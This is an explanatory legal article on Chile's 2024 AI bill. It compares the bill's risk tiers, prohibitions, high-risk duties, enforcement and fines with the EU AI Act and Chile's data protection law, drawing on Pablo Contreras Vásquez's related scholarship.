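# Pablo Contreras Vásquez on Chile's proposed AI law and its EU-style risk model

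## Contreras, data protection and the origins of Chile's AI bill

Pablo Contreras Vásquez is a Chilean scholar of constitutional law and personal data protection. On 7 May 2024 the government of President Gabriel Boric sent the Chamber of Deputies a bill to regulate artificial intelligence, Boletín 16821-19 (the bill's file number in Congress). Like the European Union's AI Act, the bill sets duties according to the risk of each use of AI. It would also leave enforcement to a data protection agency, which places the bill in a field where Contreras had been publishing for years.

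Searches found no article, talk or interview in which Contreras assesses the bill as a whole or its risk model, and no confirmation that he wrote "Convergencia internacional y caminos propios", a piece on AI regulation in Latin America. His published work on the bill is a section on its article 8 in a joint article from late 2025 about human oversight of automated decisions. His other relevant work is on related subjects, and the most important pieces are two 2020 articles in which he examines how Chile adopts European ideas about data.

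### Career and writings

Contreras studied law at Universidad Alberto Hurtado and earned a master's degree and a doctorate at Northwestern University. In 2020 he taught constitutional law at Universidad Autónoma de Chile. By January 2024 he had moved to Universidad Central de Chile, where he directed a chair in legal technology, according to the curriculum vitae in *Convocatoria Grupo de Reflexión* (2024), a call for participants issued by Academia Judicial, Chile's training school for judges. He has since become director of Universidad Central's doctorate in law. His name is common, but his work from both universities carries the same ORCID, a permanent identifier for researchers.

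Contreras's CV lists several works and talks on AI by title and venue. He and Michelle Azuaje, who works on AI and intellectual property, edited *Inteligencia Artificial y Derecho* (2021). He also wrote a chapter with Karina Soto on facial recognition and ethics (2023), and he leads a publicly funded project on the limits of automated decisions in state administration. In 2020 he spoke about AI, privacy and a "control-centric" regulation of personal data at the Ministry of Science, which later drafted the AI bill. In 2021 he gave a talk on the constitutional dilemmas of regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where companies can test products under adapted rules. The 2024 bill also provides for such sandboxes.

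From April to June 2024 Contreras and Azuaje were to lead an online discussion group on AI for members of the judiciary. By coincidence, Academia Judicial had scheduled the first session on AI in the courts for 7 May, the day the bill went to Congress. That August a conference programme from Universidad del Desarrollo (2024) listed a talk called "The myth of neurorights in Chile" by a Pablo Contreras, very likely the same man. The talk was on another subject, since neurorights are proposed legal protections for brain activity and the data drawn from it.

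*Intervención, supervisión y control humano en las decisiones automatizadas* (Azuaje Pirela, Coddou Mc Manus et al., 2025) compares European and Chilean rules that put a person somewhere in an automated decision. Contreras is the third of its four authors. The article opens with a complaint by the legal scholars Hideyuki Matsumi and Daniel Solove that laws call for a human as if that solved the problem, without specifying what the human is supposed to do.

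There are different reasons for wanting a human involved, and they favour different rules. If the purpose is accuracy, the case for human review depends on evidence, and the authors accept that machines already do better at some tasks. Human review may still help in exceptional cases, because a system optimised on past data may miss the circumstance that ought to change the result. Another argument rests on dignity and democratic legitimacy. Even where the machine is more accurate, people affected by a decision about their rights may be owed a human who answers for it. Finally, a human presence can make an opaque system easier for the public to trust.

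Azuaje Pirela and three co-authors write that the bill, which they cite under the file number it shares with an earlier members' bill, partly follows the European model. This remark is descriptive and does not assess whether following Europe is wise. They add that the bill's rule on human control has to fit into existing Chilean law, and that this calls for deeper thought.

### A right to control one's data

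In 2018 Chile added the protection of personal data to article 19 No. 4 of its constitution, the clause on private life. In *El derecho a la protección de datos personales*, Contreras (2020) counts only one earlier right, the freedom of artistic creation, that was added to the 1980 constitution by amendment. He examines the legislative record to establish what kind of right Congress created in 2018.

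Contreras concludes that data protection is a right of informational self-determination, meaning a person's right to control what is done with information about them. This differs from privacy, which keeps others out of a part of life that someone wants to keep closed. A telephone number in a public directory is not secret, but whether a company may use it for any purpose it likes is still a question of data protection. A customer can also withdraw consent from a company that has broken no law. This control is based on human dignity. The state has to treat people as capable of planning their own lives, and nobody may reduce them to a means for public or private ends.

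Some deputies doubted that the amendment was needed, since the Constitutional Tribunal had already derived the right from private life in 2011. One dismissed the reform as "heavenly music" that would protect no data in practice. Contreras finds three answers in the debates: the amendment put pressure on Congress to replace the weak 1999 data law, Law 19.628; it separated the new right from privacy and property; and it made the *recurso de protección*, a quick constitutional action before the courts, available for the new right.

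A harder dispute concerned how detailed the text should be. The original proposal listed what people could demand: access to their data, correction, cancellation, and an end to processing they object to. Chilean lawyers call these the ARCO rights, after their Spanish initials. The President then proposed wording that dropped the list and left the "form and conditions" to ordinary law. Its supporters feared that a list would become outdated, and pointed out that the original already omitted the right to move one's data from one service to another. Contreras finds this unconvincing because Congress could have added the missing right, or named the core rights and let later laws add to them.

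He still argues that the ARCO rights belong to the essential core of the constitutional right, so ordinary legislation cannot abolish them. His reason is that nobody disputed them in the debates. This is the most contestable step in the article. Congress considered the words and removed them, and the same record could support the view that it wanted to let later legislators decide.

A group of deputies also wanted the constitution to declare personal data the property of the person concerned. The committee refused, and Contreras thinks it was right to. An owner who sells something has no further say over it, but someone who has handed over data can still revoke consent or demand a correction.

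Contreras observes that only three speakers in the whole debate cited the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 data law, although it was about to become the standard for other countries. He also observes that by 2020 politicians agreed that Chile needed a supervisory authority independent of the government, but had not settled which body that should be.

### Borrowing a European rule

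By then, the replacement for the 1999 law was before the Senate. His other article of that year, *¿Abriendo la caja de Pandora?* (Contreras Vásquez and Trigo Kramcsák, 2020), examines the bill's clause on "legitimate interest", a ground on which European law lets an organisation process personal data without the person's consent. Pablo Trigo was a lawyer at the Consejo para la Transparencia, the body that oversees access to public information.

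The authors do not treat consent as the best legal basis for processing personal data. People deal with a few dominant companies whose terms they cannot negotiate, so their consent is weak evidence that their data is well protected. Legitimate interest, another legal basis, is a vague idea, but European law limits it with a three-step test. The organisation must have an interest that the law recognises. The processing must be necessary for that interest, which it is not if a less intrusive method would work. Finally, the person's rights and freedoms must not outweigh the interest.

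Contreras Vásquez and Trigo Kramcsák compare the Chilean clause with this model on four factors, starting with its definition. The text that a Senate committee approved in October 2019 allowed processing as long as it did not "affect" the person's rights and freedoms. The European test is whether those rights "prevail". Read literally, the Chilean verb removes the third step, because any harm to the person, however slight, would rule the ground out. The clause was therefore stricter than its model and lacked the flexibility that was the reason for having it. Chilean courts might read the weighing back in, as they had done with the same verb in the law on access to public information, but that was not guaranteed.

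The government had proposed listing examples of legitimate interest in the clause, such as fraud prevention and network security, but the committee left them out. The authors recommend that legislators consult the examples in the GDPR's preamble when considering the clause's scope. The bill was stricter than European law on children's data, since it did not allow organisations to rely on legitimate interest to process it.

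The authors are most worried about safeguards. Under the GDPR, a person can object to this kind of processing, and the organisation must then prove that it has compelling reasons to continue. High-risk processing also requires an impact assessment, a written analysis of how it could affect people. The Chilean bill required organisations to disclose the interest they relied on, but it did not spell out a matching right to object. The authors warn that this gap could jeopardise people's self-determination in the very cases where their data is used without permission.

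The last factor is an older Chilean exception for data from publicly accessible sources, which European law does not have and which carries far fewer duties. If both grounds are available, an organisation has every reason to choose the less strict one. Contreras Vásquez and Trigo Kramcsák suggest a closed list of public sources and a preference for whichever ground protects people better. Their general fear is that Chile will adopt a European permission without some of the duties that make it tolerable in Europe.

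The bills they were analysing became Law 21.719, which was published in December 2024 and applies only after a long transition period. It rewrites the 1999 law along European lines. Companies and public bodies need a lawful ground for processing personal data, and the law adds alternatives to consent, which was almost the only ground before. People gain stronger rights over their data, including portability. Article 8 bis covers automated decisions. A new Data Protection Agency (Agencia de Protección de Datos Personales) supervises organisations, and those that break the rules face fines. In May 2024, before the agency existed, the government also gave it the task of enforcing the AI bill.

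### Rules according to risk

Risk-based regulation makes legal duties heavier as the possible harm grows. *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (Radio Nuevo Mundo, 2024), a report on the Chilean bill, opens with a contrast that illustrates the idea, between an algorithm meant to influence emotions and one that recommends music. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies this approach mainly to uses of AI. It bans a few practices outright, including some kinds of social scoring. It permits high-risk uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring, if the provider, who puts the system on the market, manages its risks, documents it and designs it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, who uses the system in an activity, also has duties. The main duty for chatbots and deepfakes is disclosure, and most other systems carry few obligations or none. A separate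 chapter covers general-purpose models, which can serve almost any use.

Data protection law gives people rights over information because it is about them, whether or not its use is dangerous, while the AI Act puts conditions on a product and on those who sell and use it. The two approaches overlap, for example in the GDPR's impact assessments. But a system classed as low-risk under an AI law can still process personal data unlawfully, so a country that adopts both kinds of law has to work out how they fit together.

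### From a members' bill to a government bill

In Chile, the President can introduce a bill by *mensaje* (message) and members of Congress can introduce one by *moción* (motion). A committee of the first chamber studies the bill, and the chamber votes first "in general", on whether to legislate on the subject, and then "in particular", on the individual provisions. Members and the President can propose amendments (*indicaciones*). A substitute amendment replaces the whole text, as the President's did in the data protection reform of 2018. The second chamber then repeats the process. If it changes the text, the bill returns to the first chamber for a third stage, and if that chamber rejects the changes, a joint committee looks for a compromise. Congress can also combine bills on the same subject, as it did with the two data protection bills. Contreras Vásquez and Trigo Kramcsák complain that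 the advisers who merged those bills left no public minutes.

The first of the two AI bills now joined together was a motion, Boletín 15869-19. The Chamber of Deputies took note of it on 26 April 2023 and sent it to its committee on the future, science and technology. The text, published by Diario Constitucional (2024), states that it is based on the European regulation and wrongly adds that the EU adopted that regulation in 2021. The deputies worked from a draft that the European Commission had proposed that year. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, after adding rules on general-purpose models and making other changes.

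They also had an aim of their own, an area of "digital sovereignty" for AI systems, according to Facultad de Medicina UC's *Minuta Proyecto de Ley Inteligencia Artificial y Robotica* (2023). In July 2023, the bill was not on the agenda for the committee's coming sessions, according to the same note.

The government introduced its own bill just over a year after the motion, when the European text was nearly final. The bill kept the European approach and set out four levels of risk. Radio Nuevo Mundo reports that a Technical Advisory Council of experts would help define these levels, and also describes testing spaces and measures for smaller companies. Congress combined the two bills, which were still pending in June 2026, when Deslandes (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, reported for the International Bar Association on Latin American countries that follow the EU model. Centro de Políticas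 Públicas UC's *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (2025) holds that Chilean rules must be able to work alongside those of other countries, which requires some shared standards. This is a practical argument for following the EU model. The paper also warns that when Congress debates bills without reaching agreement, companies are left unsure of the law and people are left without protection.

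## The risk tiers of the May 2024 bill

In Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (2024), a long explanation by the government precedes the bill's 31 articles. The government preferred broad and simple standards, leaving the detail to regulations that the executive would issue later. Others have since proposed abandoning the tiers, including Centro de Políticas Públicas UC and, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026), the current government.

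The bill's drafters drew on an earlier version of the EU's AI Act as well as the final text. The government's explanation describes the Act as adopted in March 2024, when the European Parliament voted for it, but several of the bill's clauses match Parliament's June 2023 negotiating position. Article 4, for example, binds everyone the bill covers to general principles such as human oversight and non-discrimination. Parliament had proposed a similar article, but the final Act keeps it only in the preamble. The bill's definition of "significant risk" also follows the 2023 wording.

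### What the bill covers

Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The government took this definition from the OECD, whose definition the EU also followed. A payroll program that only applies a formula someone has written arguably infers nothing, so the definition would not cover it.

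The bill would apply to providers who put systems on the Chilean market and to deployers domiciled in Chile, including state bodies. It does not treat a private user as a deployer. It would also cover importers, distributors and authorised representatives based in Chile, as well as foreign providers and deployers if anyone uses their system's output in the country.

Article 2 exempts national defence systems, which the Ministry of Defence would list in a confidential resolution. Research and testing before launch are also exempt if they respect fundamental rights, but testing in real conditions is not. The last exemption covers AI components under free and open-source licences, unless a provider markets them as part of a high-risk system. In Europe, open-source systems lose their exemption if they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency rules. The Chilean text mentions only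 high-risk systems so, read literally, it would exempt an open-source component even inside a system that the bill bans.

### Prohibited uses

Systems of unacceptable risk are those incompatible with respect for fundamental rights. Article 5 forbids putting them on the market or into service, and article 6 lists seven kinds.

| Article 6 | Prohibited systems | Exceptions | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
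| (a) | Use imperceptible techniques to induce actions that damage the affected person's physical or mental health | Authorised therapy with specific, express and informed consent, plus health authorisation where the law requires it | Art. 5(1)(a) |
| (b) | Exploit vulnerabilities such as age, disability or poverty in order to alter behaviour substantially or limit a person's will, and cause actual or potential harm; also systems that are harmful or affect people's honour, integrity or free sexual development, especially children's | None | Art. 5(1)(b), for the first part only |
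| (c) | Categorise people biometrically by sensitive personal data, or by inferences about it, with harmful or unjustifiably discriminatory results | Authorised therapy, on the same conditions | Art. 5(1)(g) |
| (d) | Score people by social behaviour, socioeconomic level or personal characteristics, with harmful or unjustifiably discriminatory results | None | Art. 5(1)(c) |
| (e) | Identify people remotely and in real time from video in publicly accessible places | Public security and criminal prosecution bodies, for crimes, the execution of sentences and threats to public security | Art. 5(1)(h) |
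| (f) | Build or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | None | Art. 5(1)(e) |
| (g) | Infer emotions in criminal law enforcement, criminal procedure, border management, workplaces or schools | None | Art. 5(1)(f) |

The bill differs most from the Act in its treatment of facial recognition in public. Real-time remote biometric identification compares people's faces or other bodily features with a database, from a distance and without significant delay. The European ban applies to the police, who may use the technology only to search for particular victims or missing persons, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They normally need advance permission from a judge or an independent authority.

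The Chilean ban applies to everyone, but its exception exempts the police and prosecutors from most of it. They could use such systems to prevent, investigate or punish any *crimen* or *simple delito*, terms that cover all but the most minor offences in Chilean law. The bill does not itself require a warrant and only refers to what other laws provide. For example, the police could scan a crowd for someone wanted for an ordinary theft, but a shopping centre could not scan its visitors' faces. The bill therefore restricts private surveillance more than the Act does, and state surveillance much less.

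The bill's ban on social scoring is broader than the European one, probably by accident. The European ban applies when a score leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the original data, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. The bill drops both limits and adds socioeconomic level to the list of criteria. Read literally, it would cover a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant earns too little, since the bank has classified the applicant by socioeconomic level and treated them unfavourably. Only the word "generic" in the heading suggests that the drafters had something broader in mind than a credit score. Kliemt.blog (2025), a law-firm site, reports a worry that the bill would prohibit systems businesses use every day, and this clause gives that worry some basis. Contreras and Trigo had found the same effect in the data protection bill's clause on legitimate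 interest.

Article 6(a) of the bill, the clause on hidden manipulation, is narrower than its counterpart in the EU's AI Act. It covers only imperceptible techniques and damage to the affected person's own health. The Act also covers deceptive techniques that people can perceive, and any significant harm, including financial loss and harm to others. The bill would not cover an app that used imperceptible techniques to make people empty their savings accounts, unless the app also exploited a vulnerability under article 6(b).

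The second paragraph of Article 6(b), on honour and sexual development, has the opposite defect. The words "harmful and/or affect" join its conditions so loosely that almost any harmful system could qualify. The government's explanation shows a particular concern for children online, and a program that makes sexual images of real people seems an obvious target. The Act as adopted in 2024 has no equivalent of this paragraph.

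The bill's ban on inferring emotions is wider than the European one, which covers only workplaces and education and allows medical and safety uses. The European Parliament's 2023 position, like the bill, had included law enforcement and borders. Unlike the European law, the bill does not ban systems that predict, solely from a profile or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Article 3 of the bill defines profiling, but no other article uses the term.

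### The test for high risk

Under article 7, a system is high-risk when it presents a significant risk of harm to health, safety, constitutional rights, the environment or consumers' rights. Whether a risk is significant depends on its severity, intensity, probability and duration, and on its capacity to affect one or more people. The bill defines "risk" only as possible harm to natural persons, so it is unclear how anyone would assess damage to the environment alone.

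Europe relies less on a general test. Article 6 of the Act provides two routes into the tier. One is for products such as medical devices and lifts: an AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and EU product law already requires an outside body to assess the product. The other route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
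- education
- employment
- essential public and private services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

A system on the list can be exempt from the tier if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not apply to any system that profiles people.

Article 30 leaves the list of high-risk systems to a regulation from the Ministry of Science instead of an annex to the bill. Under article 15, the Technical Advisory Council proposes the list's contents and updates them at least every two years. A ministry can revise a regulation faster than Congress can amend a law, which is an advantage in this field. However, article 30 applies the duties to the systems on the list, so a system could meet the test in article 7 and carry none of those duties because the ministry had not listed it.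 Members of Congress would also vote on the high-risk tier without knowing which systems it contained, although they could read every prohibition.

The law could also take effect before the list exists. It would enter into force on the first working day of the year after its publication, while the ministry would have twelve months from publication to issue the regulation. If the law were published in December, it would be in force within weeks, and the list might follow almost a year later. A transitional provision seems intended to suspend the affected rules until the regulation exists, but it refers to "the regulation of article 25", and article 25 is about fines.

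The EU has also had timing problems. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The duties would apply from December 2027 at the latest for the uses in Annex III and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and the EU governments had to agree to the change. The proposal would also have eased some duties for smaller companies, but it kept the division into prohibited, high-risk and other systems.

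### The duties of high-risk systems

The seven rules in article 8 follow the order of articles 9 to 15 of the Act:

- **Risk management:** a continuous assessment over the system's whole life, with regular reviews and measures for failure.
- **Data governance:** controls on training data that suit the context and purpose, as far as technically possible.
- **Technical documentation:** intelligible papers that demonstrate compliance.
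- **Records:** the capacity to log information and security events during operation.
- **Transparency:** a design that operators and recipients can reasonably understand, with outputs that operators can interpret.
- **Human oversight:** a design that lets technically trained people supervise the system in proportion to its risks.
- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** an adequate and consistent level throughout the system's life.

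Most of the Chilean rules are one or two paragraphs long, while each European article has several. The Act requires providers to examine training sets for biases and gaps, whereas the bill requires suitable data governance. The bill's implementing regulation would set the minimum content of the rules and could set different standards for smaller companies.

The bill's shorter wording matters most for human oversight. Under the European rule, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The bill's Article 8(f) requires that trained people be able to supervise the system but does not mention a power to overrule it. Matsumi and Solove's criticism of laws that leave the human's task undefined fits this wording well.

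Article 8 also doesn't specify who must comply. It addresses its rules to "high-risk AI systems" themselves, while the Act assigns separate duties to providers and deployers. Article 9 is clearer, since it requires the operator to immediately deactivate, withdraw or recall a system that does not meet the rules. But "operator" covers everyone from the provider to the distributor.

Article 10 makes deployers responsible for monitoring a system after its sale, a task that the Act gives to providers. This may be a drafting slip, because in the next paragraph the monitoring system collects data "provided by deployers", which makes more sense if somebody else runs it. As the text stands, a small firm that buys a product would have to monitor it, even though its maker knows far more about it and hears from all its customers.

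### Who classifies a system

Companies would classify their own systems against the official list, and nobody would have to certify a system before it went on the market, as Radio Nuevo Mundo reports. The Data Protection Agency could later demand information and fine a company that ignored the duties for its system's tier.

In the EU, too, the provider first decides whether a use falls under Annex III, and for most of those uses it assesses its own compliance without an outside certifier. But it must complete that assessment before the sale, sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark and enter the system in an EU database. A provider that considers a listed system harmless must record its reasons and also register the system. The Chilean bill requires none of these steps. This spares companies paperwork, but the agency would have no register of high-risk systems and might learn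 of a wrong classification only after something went wrong.

Even then, reporting would be voluntary. Under article 13, anyone who identifies a serious incident may report it to the agency, which informs the operator. The operator then has at most 72 hours after learning of the incident to notify the people affected. European providers of high-risk systems must themselves report serious incidents to the authorities.

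### Limited risk and no evident risk

A limited-risk system, such as a chatbot, presents a non-significant risk of manipulation, deception or error because it interacts with people. Article 12 requires providers and deployers to try to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is evident from the circumstances. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime are exempt, except those the public uses to report offences. The regulation would list the systems in this tier too.

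The bill uses the Spanish verb *procurar*, to endeavour, so even this modest duty is weaker than the one in article 50 of the Act. Article 50 also requires providers to mark synthetic images, sound, video and text in a machine-readable way, and deployers to disclose deepfakes. The bill has no equivalent. Its tier depends on interaction, so a fabricated video of a politician, which people only watch, would probably fall outside it.

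All remaining systems belong to the tier of no evident risk. In its explanation of the bill, the government promises measures of varying intensity for every tier below the prohibited one, but the articles contain no specific duties for this group. The general principles of article 4 still apply, and anyone harmed by an AI system can sue for damages under article 28.

### General-purpose models

The bill has no rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Lecture slides from DCC UChile, the University of Chile's computer science department, list the duties that the EU's AI Act places on providers of these models. Every provider must prepare technical documentation, respect copyright rules and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess risks, maintain cybersecurity and report energy use.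 The Act presumes such risk when training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation.

The bill defines a "technology provider" as one who supplies deployers with software components or pre-trained models. That provider's only specific duty is to help the operator withdraw a high-risk system that breaks the rules. A company that built a hiring tool on a language model from abroad would have to document the tool, but the bill would give it no right to information about how the model worked. Magliona Markovicth (2024), in *Proyecto de ley que regula la inteligencia artificial en Chile*, criticises the bill's lack of clarity on generative AI and the complexity of its risk classification.

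The bill departs from European law on copyright. Article 31 would let anyone copy lawfully published works for data analysis without permission or payment, as long as the copying was not a disguised exploitation of the works. European law lets rightsholders opt out of commercial text and data mining, and the EU AI Act requires model providers to have a policy for respecting those opt-outs.

### Software that ranks job applicants

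Suppose a company in Madrid sells a retailer in Santiago software that reads CVs and ranks applicants. The retailer is the deployer and the Madrid company is the provider. The bill covers the provider because it sells the system in Chile.

Article 7 suggests that hiring software would be high risk. Chile's constitution forbids workplace discrimination not based on ability or suitability, and software trained on past hiring decisions can repeat their biases on every applicant. But the bill doesn't name recruitment, so the duties in article 8 would begin only when the ministry put it on the list. The ministry probably would, since Annex III of the Act includes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026) also reports a Senate summary of the bill that lists employment among the uses with stricter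 limits and heavier obligations.

A rejected applicant might argue that the software is banned social scoring, since it classifies people by personal characteristics and leaves some of them worse off. A court would probably refuse to read article 6(d) so broadly, because that reading would prohibit most selection software. The European limits would have clearly ruled out the argument.

In practice, most of article 8 would fall to the Madrid company, because it controls the design. It would have to look for ways the ranking could go wrong, such as marking down career breaks, and check its training data for these problems. It would also have to write the documentation, build in logs and make the rankings clear enough for a recruiter to interpret. The retailer would need a trained person to supervise the system, although no clause expressly gives it this duty. Under article 10 it would also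 have to document its monitoring, which might involve comparing how the software ranks men and women with similar experience. If the software broke the rules, the retailer would have to stop using it.

The applicants would have fewer rights than in Europe, where an employer must tell them that it is using a high-risk system and, on request, explain the system's part in a decision that significantly affects them. Kliemt.blog describes the Chilean bill as silent on algorithm-based decisions. That is a fair description of the rights of people ranked by the software, but it is too strong for a system under article 8. A reading list from the Universidad Austral de Chile (UACh) includes a related paper by Contreras and Pablo Viollier on the right to an explanation under the GDPR and Chile's data protection reform.

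If the software also interviewed applicants by chat, the disclosure duty in article 12 would not apply, because it covers only limited-risk systems. Transparency would depend on article 8 and the general principles. Under the Act, the two sets of duties apply together.

Suppose the Madrid company adds video interviews and scores each applicant's enthusiasm from face and voice. Article 6(g) bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces, so the provider could not sell this product, whatever documentation or supervision came with it. The retailer would risk the heaviest class of fine by using it. The company could argue that an applicant at home is not in a workplace. But the European Commission's 2025 guidelines extend the equivalent European ban to recruitment, and the same reading makes sense in Chile because a job applicant has little more freedom than an employee to refuse. Switching from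 video to written answers might not make the feature lawful either, because article 6(g) does not require that the inference come from biometric data.

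## Enforcement and fit with Chilean law

If the Santiago retailer used the enthusiasm score anyway, a rejected applicant could complain to the Data Protection Agency, and the agency could fine the retailer. The agency could enforce the prohibitions without further rules, but it could not enforce the duties for high-risk systems until the science ministry issued its list.

### The council, the ministry and the agency

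Centro de Innovación UC's *Regulacion de IA en Chile* (2024) mentions giving existing institutions new functions and creating a commission of experts as two ways to govern AI. The bill does both, but its experts only advise.

The science minister, or an official the minister chooses, would chair the fifteen-member Technical Advisory Council. Eight members would represent state bodies, including the ministries of defence and economy, the Data Protection Agency and the cybersecurity agency. The minister would pick the other seven for two-year terms: three academics, two people from the technology industry and two from civil society. None of them would receive a fee. Nine members would make a quorum and a majority of those present would decide, so five votes could settle the proposed list of high-risk systems.

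The ministry would then issue the regulation, which would also set out the measures operators must have ready if a high-risk system fails. The bill does not require the ministry to accept the council's proposal. The ministry would therefore decide how much of Chile's AI industry must meet the heavier duties, while also promoting that industry.

The agency would enforce both the law and the regulation. It could demand information from any operator, summon managers, employees and advisers, and resolve complaints from people affected. The government argued for this agency because every AI system runs on data, but that only partly justifies the choice, since the agency's field is personal data. The choice makes more sense for facial recognition, hiring and credit scoring, which all depend on personal data, than for software that controls a lift or a mine's ventilation, which can kill people without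 processing any data about them. Such software could still count as high risk, because the bill's test covers health, safety and the environment. The EU leaves AI in regulated products largely to the authorities that already supervise those products. The Chilean bill gives sector regulators no role in enforcement, and it does not mention the consumer protection service, although the bill protects consumers' rights.

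The bill is also weak on funding. It charges its first-year costs to the science ministry's budget, which the finance ministry may top up, and provides no staff or funds for the agency.

### From a complaint to the courts

The agency could open a case after a complaint or on its own initiative. It would put one official in charge and send the retailer a statement of charges setting out the facts and the rules at issue. The retailer would have fifteen working days to answer. If important facts were in dispute, the agency could open a ten-day period for evidence, and it would have to give reasons for refusing any evidence the retailer requested. Its decision would have to address every defence. The procedure could last no more than six months, which is short for a case about how a model works, especially when the company that built it is in Madrid.

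The retailer could challenge the decision within fifteen days before the Court of Appeals where it is domiciled. The court could suspend the fine if enforcing it might cause irreparable damage. It could uphold, cancel or change the penalty after receiving a report from the agency and, if it chose, taking evidence. The losing side would have ten working days to appeal to the Supreme Court, which would decide without a hearing. Article 27 allows anyone harmed by an unlawful final decision to challenge it this way, so an applicant whose complaint the agency had dismissed probably could too.

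Chile's constitution requires Congress to consult the Supreme Court on bills that affect the powers of the courts. The Court's reply of 21 June 2024, Poder Judicial's *Informe de proyecto de ley que “Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial”* (2024), describes the risk tiers without assessing them and focuses on article 27, which the Chamber had asked about. Chile has around a hundred procedures for challenging administrative decisions, each with its own rules. The Court would prefer specialised administrative courts, with a uniform procedure until they exist. The Court found that article 27 broadly follows the model it settled on in 2021.

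The Supreme Court's reservations were about details. It wanted the bill to let claimants correct a defective claim before the court rejects it, and to specify what kind of appeal the Supreme Court would hear. The Court thinks parties should be able to seek annulment for errors of law or procedure, but not to bring an ordinary appeal.

The Court also wanted a different rule on where to sue. Its model lets claimants choose between the places where the authority took the decision, where the decision had its effects, and where any property involved is located. The Madrid company has no domicile in Chile, so the bill's wording leaves it unclear which court would hear its challenge, a problem the Court's model would solve.

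### Fines and gaps

The bill sets its maximum fines in UTM, an inflation-adjusted unit that Chilean law uses for penalties. The conversions below use the rates of 2 December 2026.

| Infringement | What it covers | Maximum fine | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Transparency rules for limited-risk systems | 5,000 UTM | 364 million pesos (US$356,000) |
| Serious | Article 8 rules for high-risk systems | 10,000 UTM | 728 million pesos (US$713,000) |
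| Very serious | Putting a prohibited system into service, or using one | 20,000 UTM | 1.46 billion pesos (US$1.4 million) |

The EU AI Act allows fines for prohibited practices of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Chilean bill's maximum is about €1.3 million. Within that limit, the agency would have to consider the operator's size and sales, the number of people affected, and any effort to limit the harm. Law 21.719 has the same three basic ceilings but allows higher fines for repeat offenders, including a share of a large company's revenue. The AI bill has no such provision. A large company might treat the fine as a cost, particularly since the bill gives the agency no express power to order a system switched off.

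Article 24's list of infringements also omits several of the bill's duties. The article does not penalise an operator that fails to monitor a high-risk system, withdraw a defective one, notify the victims of a serious incident or answer the agency's questions. It punishes anyone who puts a prohibited system into service or uses one, but not a seller who has put one on the market but not yet supplied a customer. Companies in a regulatory sandbox would pay no fines if they followed the agreed plan and followed in good faith the guidance of the public body running the sandbox. They would still be liable for damage.

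It is also doubtful whether the agency could fine public bodies. The bill's definitions of provider and deployer cover natural persons, legal persons and state bodies, but its penalty clause covers only natural and legal persons. A ministry could cite that difference in its defence.

The bill also raises a constitutional question. In Chile a statute has to describe the conduct it punishes, although the Constitutional Tribunal has let regulations fill in the details of administrative offences. Article 6 of the bill contains the prohibitions, but the bill does not list the high-risk systems. Durand-González and Gerbaud-Kern (2025), in *Problemas para la puesta en práctica del régimen de responsabilidad civil*, see a possible conflict with the principle that certain matters belong in statute. They also point out that the bill defines "risk" and "significant risk" in nearly the same way, without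 specifying how much worse a significant risk has to be. Congress could reduce the problem by writing clearer criteria into the law.

### Overlap with data protection law

Article 8 bis of Law 21.719 lets people object to decisions that are based on automated processing of their data and have legal effects or affect them significantly. An organisation may still make such decisions with the person's consent, for a contract or under another law. It must then provide safeguards, including an explanation, human intervention and a chance to have the decision reviewed. The article gives the rejected applicant much of what the AI bill leaves out.

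However, the two laws require different kinds of human involvement. Article 8(f) of the AI bill is about design, and a trained employee who monitors the rankings as a whole might satisfy it without opening an individual application. A review under article 8 bis concerns one person's case. The retailer would need to arrange both, and the bill connects them only through a general principle that AI systems must comply with data protection rules. This leaves unresolved the fit with existing law that Azuaje Pirela, Contreras and their co-authors had asked for.

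The risk assessment requirements also overlap. Law 21.719 requires an impact assessment before high-risk data processing begins. Article 8(a) of the AI bill lets operators build their continuous risk assessment into procedures that another law already requires, so the retailer could keep a single file. But the agency is to publish guidance on which data processing needs an assessment, and the ministry would list the high-risk AI systems, so one could class the same software as high-risk when the other does not.

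If the retailer analysed applicants' faces without a lawful ground, it could break both laws. The bill has no rule on whether the agency should then impose one fine or two, but a single agency would handle both breaches, which is a practical argument for the government's choice. Overlaps with other authorities are harder, and they already arise under the data law. *Una Introduccion a la LPDP* (2024), a guide to that law whose authors thank Contreras for his comments, covers the problem of powers that the agency shares with other public bodies.

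Guerra (2026), in *Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial en el Estado chileno*, a report for the Library of Congress, lists further rules for public bodies that use AI, including the statutes on administrative procedure and access to information and the constitutional duty to act within the law. Most of the rules specific to AI are only guidance. In 2023 the science ministry sent a circular to 309 public bodies, asking them among other things to consider whether AI was the right tool before adopting it. In 2024 the Consejo para la Transparencia recommended that authorities publish details of automated systems that affect fundamental rights, such as those that allocate subsidies or school places. Under the Supreme Court's 2025 code of ethics, a judge's decision must remain human, but the code creates no legal obligations. The AI bill would add binding duties, provided the agency could enforce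 them against the state.

### Suing for damages

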